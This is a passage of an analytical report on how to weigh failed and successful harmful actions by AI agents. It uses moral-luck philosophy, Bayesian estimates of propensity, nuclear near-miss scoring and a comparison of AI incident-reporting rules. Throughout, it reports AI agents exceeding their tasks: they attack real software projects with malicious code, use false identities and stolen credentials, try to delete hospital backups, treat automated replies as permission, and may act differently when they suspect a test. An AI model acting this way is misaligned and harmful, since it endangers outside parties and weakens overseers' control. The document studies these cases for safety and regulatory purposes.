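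OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that a model's conduct can be enough to prompt a response, even when it has harmed nobody. But OpenAI made that decision two months after the Hugging Face breach, and three days after announcing that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The harm done by earlier agents may have made the company stricter with this model, and it might have released a similar one in the spring.

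Publicity mattered mainly because it led people to look. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI made an announcement about something else, and by then the package had already run on 15 systems. Google's hacks were four months old when a newspaper asked about them. In these cases the harm brought no public response until somebody drew attention to it. But AISI shut down its tests a week before it told the public anything, so publicity doesn't explain every response.

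Anthropic also initially read too much into the good outcome of a single run. In the third incident in its July report, an internal research model broke into a company's application, identified the target as real and stopped without outside intervention. Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When its researchers later reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, and they concluded that its stopping "may have been a lucky outcome".

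The heaviest response from outside the companies so far has followed the most harmful case. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means endangering a whole community. The state wants court orders, any profits OpenAI made through misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

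OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Owen might make the same complaint about Nora. The complaint has some force, because agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real organisations. But the companies differed in how careful they were, not only in luck. OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the breach, whereas Anthropic did not know that its test environment was connected. Bonta's case also rests on how OpenAI ran its tests, and he calls the breach "only one of 80 known incidents" in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing in all 80 cases, though they may not all have been attacks.

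There are too few cases to tell how much weight anyone gave to harm. Nobody knows what AISI would have done if the maintainer had accepted the code. The organisations also had different powers, as Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5 while AISI can only change how it tests the model. Several responses had more than one cause. OpenAI, for example, attributes its new safeguards partly to the Hugging Face breach and partly to the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model.

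The published cases are also a small and probably unrepresentative selection. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Failed actions are especially likely to be missing from the public record, because they leave no victim to complain. On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, but could not say with confidence whose agents had made them.

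## What does a failed action reveal, and how can its gravity be measured?

People may judge failed wrongdoers leniently because they usually know little about them. We can seldom observe how firmly a gunman meant to kill, but if he succeeds, he has at least shown that he was serious enough to go through with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the epistemic argument, meaning an argument about what we know, and lists Norvin Richards, Nicholas Rescher, Brian Rosebury and Judith Jarvis Thomson among its supporters. They think the result is evidence of what someone deserves but doesn't change it.

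David Friedman points out in *Moral Luck: Part II* that an assassin who missed may be a bad shot, but may also have lost his nerve at the last moment. Similarly, a drunk driver who narrowly avoided a child may have been a little less drunk than one who hit a child. If we knew that a failed and a successful assassin, or the two drivers, had behaved in exactly the same way, we would lose this reason for judging them differently. Much as the argument predicts, most of Kneer and Machery's participants who compared the two mothers directly found them equally blameworthy.

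### Rosebury on the baby in the bath

In *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, Rosebury (1995) argues that we should judge an act by what the agent knew, or should have found out, at the time. As well as having good intentions, people should look for relevant facts and allow for their own mistakes, and they should take more care when the possible consequences are more serious. A parent who leaves a baby in a filling bath has failed to take enough care, whether or not the baby drowns.

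Rosebury disputes Nagel's claim that a parent whose baby survives has "merely" been careless. The lucky parent did something that could have ended terribly, and may break into a cold sweat remembering it. Rosebury calls the fatal case "negligence multiplied by disaster", which resembles Nagel's rough formula for culpability. But Rosebury uses the phrase to describe the parent's emotions, because horror and self-reproach intensify each other. The parent has equal reason for self-reproach whether or not the baby dies.

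Rosebury also says that actions are the best evidence we have of how strong a person's desires are, though they are not infallible. If a man confesses to cruel wishes but never acts on them, we may still feel uneasy about him. Rosebury compares him to a mushroom from a deadly species that happens to produce its own antidote. We would hesitate to eat it even if a toxicologist told us it was safe, because we could never be quite certain. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not make the man cruel.

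The epistemic argument is less convincing when a philosopher tells us all the facts. Hanna says Enoch and Marmor accept that we may hesitate to blame people for what they would have done, even in idealised examples. They attribute this to the difficulty of knowing what someone would have done, but in an idealised example we are told. Unless we are carrying over a habit from real life, where we rarely have such knowledge, ignorance cannot fully explain the hesitation. Similarly, some people accept that the two gunmen had identical intentions and still think the killer deserves more blame. Even if they are wrong, a lack of evidence about the gunmen doesn't explain their mistake.

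The argument therefore does not settle what failed wrongdoers deserve. It is more useful for predicting what an AI agent will do next, because prediction is entirely a matter of evidence.

### What a single attempt shows

Suppose we think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it attempts serious sabotage in 10 per cent of its tasks. Otherwise, it does so in only 0.1 per cent. In the first task we observe, it attempts sabotage. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new probability that the model is dangerous:

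(0.05 × 0.1) / [(0.05 × 0.1) + (0.95 × 0.001)] = 0.005 / 0.00595 ≈ 84%

One attempt raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent, because a dangerous model is a hundred times more likely than a safe one to make an attempt.

We then learn whether the attempt succeeded. If 30 per cent of such attempts succeed, whichever kind of model makes them, a success multiplies every term in the formula by 0.3 and a failure multiplies every term by 0.7. In each case the common factor cancels, so the probability stays at 84 per cent. A developer who worried about the model only after a success would be misreading the evidence, however much worse the success was for its victims.

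The number of tasks we have observed matters much more. If the model made one attempt in 20 tasks, the probability that it is dangerous is about 42 per cent, because a dangerous model would usually have made more than one attempt by then. If it made none, the probability falls below 1 per cent. A report of a single alarming incident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other tasks the model completed.

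It also matters whether the model had an opportunity to misbehave in those tasks. After its July incidents, Anthropic searched old test records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. We cannot estimate how often the models attack by dividing four by 9.2 million, because the search flagged records for containing things like web addresses, and in many of them the model may never have had access to a real target.

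### When the result is informative

Success is useful evidence when it depends on something we want to know, such as how capable a model is. Suppose a capable model succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts and a weak one in 20 per cent, and we think a particular model is equally likely to be either. The probability that it is capable then changes as follows:

- After a success: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%
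- After a failure: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 33%

A second success would raise the probability from 75 to 90 per cent.

The same calculation works for the epistemic argument if we replace capable and weak models with determined and half-hearted killers. If determined killers succeed three times as often, a death is evidence of determination. But it is much weaker evidence if a witness has already seen the gunman aim carefully and fire. Similarly, investigators with a complete log of an AI agent's actions can usually learn more about what the agent was trying to do from the log than from the result.

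A log is less useful for judging capability, because a plan that looks clever may not work. AISI, the UK institute that ran the July tests, published a clearer test of capability in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI asked OpenAI's models to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a 75 per cent success rate would have about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding 11 times in a row.

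Even these results don't show that the Astra models could break into a well-defended company. A configuration error let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no security team was trying to stop them. Because AISI asked the models to attack, the test provides no evidence that they would do so without permission.

### Measuring propensity by repeating the run

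Unlike a court judging a gunman's failed attempt, testers can give an AI model the same task as often as they like. They can therefore estimate the model's propensity, which is the rate at which it takes a given kind of action in given conditions.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs in July, or 8.2 per cent. But these runs involved seven models, which behaved very differently.

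| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall rate greatly understates how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and overstates the rate for the others. The individual rates are also uncertain. If the 43 runs were independent, Mythos 5's true rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent. The five models with no recorded misconduct averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have about a 7.5 per cent chance of behaving properly in all nine runs.

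The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. That agent's misconduct may have made theirs more likely, so the rate for Mythos 5 could be higher than if each agent had worked alone.

AISI later built a simulation to measure this behaviour without putting real people at risk. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 invented scenarios and ran each five times. In the main scenarios, the tested model received a hard hacking exercise and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Nothing suggested that the model should attack outside software projects. Other language models simulated the computer systems and the people it contacted.

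In the most serious cases, the model tried to deliver malicious code to one of those projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, although Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios. They counted an attempt whether the simulated maintainer accepted or blocked the code. This is the right way to measure propensity, because the model did not control the maintainer's decision.

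The rates still depend partly on capability. Many runs ended because the model couldn't pass a test designed to keep out bots or obtain a disposable email address. Some of those models might otherwise have delivered malicious code, so Souly and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. If GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck more often, the gap between 6.3 and 29.2 per cent would exaggerate the difference in propensity. Testers could reduce this problem by also comparing how often each model began an attack, however far it got.

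### Changed conditions and suspected tests

A small change in the instructions can greatly change how often a model attempts misconduct. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke misconduct, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49.

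According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions for the July tests listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Given that experiment, clearer instructions might have prevented many of the unsanctioned actions, though the four remaining attempts suggest they would not have prevented them all.

Rates from different tests are hard to compare for the same reason. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's hacking tests, where cheating included any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to complete the task. The same model took unsanctioned action on the internet in 2.9 per cent of its July runs and tried to plant malicious code in 6.3 per cent of the simulated ones. These figures measure different actions in different conditions, so all three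 could be accurate.

Two models can even rank differently on different tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on tests that included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But AISI found that Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than Sol. Astra may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it faces a hard hacking task and has run out of legitimate approaches. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both results and an estimate of how often users will put it in the second situation.

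Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The simulated attack rate will be too high for real conditions if a model attacks more freely because it thinks nobody real can be hurt, and too low if it behaves better because it suspects it is being watched. Souly and colleagues think that suspicion of a test may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, but they do not know how many.

Astra's explanations don't show whether its suspicions that the targets weren't real caused its attacks or were excuses for attacks it would have made anyway. The model sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation and used them to justify an attack. But it also claimed that a file's digital fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. In some runs, it attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

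The records also contain evidence that success rates would not reflect, because it does not depend on whether the malicious code got through. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that it was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Astra's requests suggest that it could recognise when an action needed authorisation, but its willingness to accept an obviously automated reply as approval suggests that this recognition did little to restrain it.

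### Stopped by a safeguard or by luck

An attempt is evidence of propensity however it fails, but why it fails affects what we can conclude about the agent's capability and the chance of stopping the next attempt.

Sometimes an agent fails because it isn't capable enough. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind to try to recover accounts. It also tried to use a server containing malicious code. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI wrote that "the setup did not work". Such a failure is evidence of limited capability, but it offers little lasting protection because the developer's next model may not make the same mistake.

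If a reliable safeguard stops the agent, the failure may reveal almost nothing about the agent's capability, since the safeguard would have stopped a much more capable agent too. The failure still gives us some reason to expect the safeguard to stop the next attempt. If the agent fails by luck, we learn little about its capability and have no reason to expect the next attempt to fail. For example, the hospital agent's stolen password had expired the day before, and a slightly newer one would have worked.

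One successful defence does not prove that a safeguard is reliable. Suppose we think a reviewer is equally likely to catch 99 per cent of malicious submissions or only 50 per cent. If he catches the first one, the probability that his rate is 99 per cent rises only from 50 to 66 per cent (0.99 / 1.49). After five catches in a row, it is about 97 per cent. A developer can therefore learn much more about a safeguard from repeated tests than from one success.

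Even a good record may not last if agents improve. Several of the July attempts failed because people were vigilant, and AISI acknowledged that it had no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer who refused the malicious code did so deliberately and correctly, so the refusal was not pure chance. But the agent did not control who reviewed the code or how carefully, and the outcome depended on both. For example, a tired maintainer might have accepted the code.

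Small differences in reliability become large over many attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, a safeguard that stops 99.9 per cent will let through one on average, while reviewers who catch 90 per cent will let through 100. An organisation that records each attempt only as "blocked" until one succeeds will miss this difference.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Nuclear regulators have long measured how serious an event was when nobody was hurt. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that looks for precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident. Its analysts estimate the probability that an event would have ended in core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to be ruined. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

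To do this, the analysts treat failures and successes differently. They take any equipment that failed as having failed, but they do not take it for granted that the other equipment would work. Suppose a pump breaks down and two backup systems prevent an accident. If the backups normally fail once in 100 uses and once in 50, and their failures are independent, the score is:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

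Both backups worked that day, but that does not change the score. This removes much of the luck from the result, because the plant gets credit for how reliable its backups are, not for whether they happened to work.

The best-known example is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside, and it was designed to resist corrosion, not to withstand that pressure. The lining held, nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so a measure based on injuries or released radiation would have given the event a score of zero. The Commission nevertheless estimated the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, taking account of other faults in the plant's safety systems.

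The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale treats such events differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created it to tell the public how serious an event is, on a scale from 1 to 7. The highest levels are for events that release large amounts of radioactive material or badly damage a reactor. An event that only weakened a plant's defences cannot be rated above level 3, however close it came to disaster. Davis-Besse received a 3. The limit is lower still where the worst possible accident would be less serious, so ratings do depend on what could have happened.

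People living near a plant need to know whether they are in danger now. That is a good reason for the limit to rank a disaster above even the closest near miss, and it doesn't imply that the operators deserve more blame for an accident. The limit therefore does not necessarily support the objectivists. The Commission's engineers want to know which weaknesses could cause the next accident, so they have no similar reason to limit the score of a near miss.

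### Scoring a thwarted AI action

Nora's agent, which tried to delete a hospital's backups, shows how a precursor score could work for AI. An analyst would take the agent's decision and its excessive access as given, then ask how often an old password like the one it found would still work. Suppose the answer is 80 per cent, and that the main copy of the records is corrupt 5 per cent of the time. The probability of permanently losing the records was then:

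0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%

If the hospital had 10,000 patients, the expected loss was 400 patients' records. Owen's agent actually destroyed records, so it did more damage, but giving Nora a score of zero would be badly wrong.

Suppose instead that the agent had found no password and could have deleted the backups only if the ordinary permission check failed, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. The probability of losing the records would then be 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. The agent decided to delete the backups and sent the command in both versions, so the first command is the same evidence of its propensity. But the event is 800 times graver in the version where the deletion failed only because the password was out of date.

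We have to decide which facts to hold fixed. If we hold every fact fixed, including the date the password expired, the agent had no chance of succeeding. If we change too many facts, almost any mistake could have caused a catastrophe. Nuclear analysts have agreed rules for making this choice and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often software maintainers accept malicious code from AI agents.

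Unlike leaking pipes, agents also look for ways around whatever stops them. The hospital agent began searching for a password because its first command had failed. If an agent that gets past one safeguard is also good at getting past the next, the safeguards' failures are not independent, and multiplying their failure rates underestimates the danger. For example, if two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, multiplying gives a combined risk of 1 in 10,000. But if agents that beat the first could beat the second half the time, the real risk would be 1 in 200.

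Testers could avoid some of this guesswork by repeatedly restarting an agent from the point just before a person or safeguard stopped it and counting how often it causes simulated harm. AISI's simulation already includes maintainers who sometimes accept malicious code, but these maintainers are language models. Researchers would need to compare their decisions with real maintainers' decisions before using the results to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

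## Do AI incident rules count harm, conduct or near misses?

Outsiders can check how close a thwarted action came to disaster only if someone reports it. Governments have begun to set rules about which AI events companies must or should report. Some rules apply only after harm, some apply to certain conduct regardless of its outcome, and some also cover near misses.

In July 2026, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project. This is a useful test case because a maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm. Several of the rules did not apply to the event because of where or when it happened, but we can still ask what each would require if it applied.

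People can have a duty to report an event without being to blame for it. Williams's lorry driver should tell the police about the child he killed, although he did nothing wrong. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Whether a reporting rule covers failures or only harmful events therefore doesn't imply anything about whether failed misconduct deserves as much blame as successful misconduct.

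### Serious incidents in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some that sort job applications, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
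- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Outcomes (a), (b) and (d) all require harm. Outcome (c) is closer to a conduct test, since a company can breach an obligation without injuring anybody. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit (c) to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, so even these incidents will usually have victims. One of the guidance's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

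Under the guidance, an incident "leads to" a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. Because this test traces a harm back to its cause, it cannot apply to an action that failed. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, and the guidance confirms that there is no duty to report an incident that isn't serious.

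A provider must sometimes report a harm that doctors prevented, because the guidance counts medical or surgical treatment as serious harm if the patient needed it to avoid a life-threatening illness or an impairment. Suppose a system recommends a dangerous dose, and a nurse notices only after the patient has taken it. If doctors then treat him and prevent lasting injury, the provider has to report a serious incident. It would not have to report the same mistake if the nurse had noticed before the patient took the dose.

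Elsewhere, the guidance excludes near misses that other wording might have covered. The Act sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which it defines to include acts *likely* to harm people in several countries. Under the guidance, such an infringement must also be a serious incident. The EU's main cybersecurity directive counts an event as significant if it caused or could have caused severe disruption. The guidance treats such an event as a serious incident under the AI Act only if the disruption occurred and was irreversible.

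Of the two careless developers, Nora and Owen, this definition would probably cover Owen's case but not Nora's. The guidance's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably restore. Owen's agent destroyed such data, while an expired password stopped Nora's agent. Whether Owen had to report the loss would also depend on whether his agent counted as a high-risk system.

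### What the EU code adds for the most capable models

Mythos 5 is a general-purpose model, and the Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable models of that kind. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is voluntary. It calls for a first report to the EU's AI Office within a set time after the company learns that its model was involved:

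- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused one of these outcomes. This covers cases where the company is unsure whether the model was the cause, but not cases where the model clearly acted and no such outcome followed.

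The cybersecurity trigger depends least on injury. The Code's examples of a serious breach include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of secure storage. That copying would count even if the model did nothing with the copy. The malicious package that 15 systems ran would probably count too, since Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to enter a company's systems. The duty arises when a model's involvement "led to" a serious breach. In the case of the refused code, the maintainer prevented such a breach, though a lawyer could argue that the code was also a cyberattack.

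The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Only one of its reporting provisions uses the term. It says that a company reporting a serious incident should include any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Suppose ten projects refused Mythos 5's code and an eleventh accepted it, causing a serious incident. The company should then tell the AI Office about the ten refusals, though not necessarily in its first report. If the eleventh project had also refused, the Code would not require the company to report any of the refusals.

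Companies that follow the Code must also look for incidents they have not noticed, by checking sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. These sources are good for finding events that hurt somebody but are less likely to mention an attack that failed, although in this case a GitHub user publicly identified the code.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

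- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

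A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the law's provision on weights.

The provision on deception requires no harm. It may not require the deception to work either, since a model can use deceptive techniques in order to subvert its developer's monitoring and still get caught. Of the four kinds, this is the closest to a law of attempts. It exempts tests designed to elicit such deception, so that developers can look for it without reporting every instance they find.

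The refused code does not fit any of the four, because nobody died or was injured and the people Mythos 5 deceived were outsiders. If the model had lied to Anthropic's own monitoring system to send the same code, the deception provision might have applied. The package that 15 systems ran does not seem to qualify either. It injured nobody, there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

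New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to covering the refused code when the legislature first passed it in 2025, but the state later narrowed the act's list of safety incidents. The original list included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Mythos 5's false identities and malicious code would plausibly have counted as such behavior, though a developer could have disputed whether they gave evidence of increased risk.

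New York's amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul said the agreed version builds on California's law and creates a common standard. Wanting a common standard is a reason for the two states to define incidents the same way, but it doesn't show that the definition should require injury.

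### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives harmful and potentially harmful events different names. An AI incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. Each category has a serious version, and an incident that disrupts a whole community or society may be an AI disaster.

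The refused code is a hazard under these definitions, since the project's users could plausibly have installed it if the maintainer had been less careful. The definitions create no duty to report anything, but they let a body that collects reports record a failed attack without counting it as a harmful one. The European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework where possible, and the Act's list of serious harms closely resembles the OECD's. But the Act has no reporting category for hazards.

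The word "plausibly" leaves a lot to judgement. If two safeguards each had to fail before anyone could be hurt, one analyst might call the event a hazard and another a routine fault. Nuclear regulators settle such disagreements about reactors with their threshold of one in a million, but nobody has the data to apply a similar threshold to AI agents.

### The American practices on loss of control

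On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Their document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI", because of an executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

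Only five months earlier, NIST was considering a definition that required harm. At a workshop in May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories. An attack *on* an AI system would count if it "actually or imminently" jeopardised the system's security, so some attacks would count before they did damage. An incident that the AI itself brought about would count only if it had "caused harm".

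Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Definitions of cybersecurity incidents commonly refer to someone who jeopardises a system "without lawful authority". That wording fits an intruder better than an agent that deletes a database using access its operator gave it.

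The October document introduces the term "SI control incident", and its definition does not mention harm. According to the National Law Review, one occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

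The word "implicit" matters for the refused code because AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave outside systems alone. A definition limited to explicit rules might not have covered what Mythos 5 did. But AISI had asked it to find data in a simulated network, and pressing a real maintainer to accept malicious code was clearly outside that task. The document also lists unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident. The event would therefore probably count as a full control incident even though the maintainer refused the code.

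The American document uses a separate term, control near-miss, for an event that was not an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Such an event came close to a loss of control, whereas a near miss in the EU's Code came close to a serious incident. Under the American definitions, an agent that breaks out of its test environment and then does nothing has still caused an incident, but if it looks for a way out and finds every route closed, the event may be a control near-miss.

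Luck can still affect the classification, because it can determine whether an agent gets past a control. Nora's agent, for example, tried a password that no longer worked. If "compromise" means defeating a control, the event was a near-miss because the control held. If breaking an implicit policy is enough, the event became an incident when the agent tried the password. The second reading fits the word "policies" better, since a person can breach a policy without defeating any safeguard.

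The definition leaves out actions that an outsider induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page for the agent to read. An executive at the security company Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also complains that the practices are written mainly for AI labs, although by his count about half of the recent incidents reached an outside party. Mitiga sells protection to such parties, but he is right that a hijacked agent can do them just as much damage as one that acts on its own. The exclusion does make sense for predicting what a model will do on its own, because an action that nobody directed is better evidence of that than one an attacker planned.

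The agencies ask organisations to meet any legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The practices also recommend keeping records of actions that a safeguard rejected, which an investigator would need to study failed attempts.

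### One refused attack under six sets of rules

The table compares how each set of rules would treat the refused code and the package that 15 systems ran, assuming the rules applied to the developer or tester concerned.

| Rules | What they count | Refused code | Package that 15 systems ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm, or a large-scale breach of rights | No report required | Probably no report required |
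| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach; near misses only as background to another report | Probably no report required | Report probably required within five days |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; also dangerous deception of the developer | No report required | Probably no report required |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California | No report required | Probably no report required |
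| OECD definitions | Actual harm as an incident, plausible harm as a hazard | Hazard; no duty to report | Probably an incident; no duty to report |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Uninstructed action that compromises controls; near-misses too | Voluntary report invited | Voluntary report invited |

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to report the refused code, and only the EU Code attaches a different reporting duty to the successful attack. The state laws treat the two attacks alike because neither reached their threshold, and the American practices do so because the agent exceeded its task in both. An objectivist and a subjectivist could each find a rule here that resembles their view, but the state laws resemble subjectivism only by accident, since California would have treated the two attacks very differently if someone had died because of the package.

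Even where a duty exists, the EU's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of the event, so a short deadline helps little if nobody notices it. The Mitiga executive points out that Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

### Why drafters ask for harm

According to the Commission's draft guidance, authorities could receive a flow of reports about events that need no action from them if the duty were not limited to serious incidents. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic had to review millions of test records to find four serious incidents. But that search also shows that a company can filter events by what the model did. A failed attempt to plant malicious code in widely used software is more serious than many successful acts that do minor damage. The risk of overload is a reason to leave out trivial events,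 whether or not they caused harm.

Drafters also need a rule that companies can apply with confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advised NIST's workshop to define reporting duties precisely and warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The forum represents leading AI developers, which have an interest in narrow duties, but a vague duty would be hard for anyone to follow. A company usually knows whether somebody died, but it may have no good way to tell whether an incident could have killed someone.

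A rule that requires harm can still be vague. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. In its draft, the Commission had to explain when property damage is serious, and suggested that it should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. A rule triggered by conduct can be easier to apply. Anyone reading the log can see that Mythos 5 invented false identities and submitted malicious code, without estimating what the code would have done.

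A harm requirement also conflicts with one of the Commission's own aims. The draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of reporting, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns early. If companies report only after serious harm, authorities can learn from the first accident of a given kind but cannot prevent it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, in line with safety research in other fields. It does not claim that regulators could use this definition as it stands.

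The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, either of which could cover a failed attack. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to help developers, researchers and governments learn from one another. The forum warns that a badly designed sharing scheme could accidentally trigger reporting duties, which might discourage companies from sharing at all.

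The October practices follow this division by leaving near-misses to voluntary sharing. NIST may later add guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a pending Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

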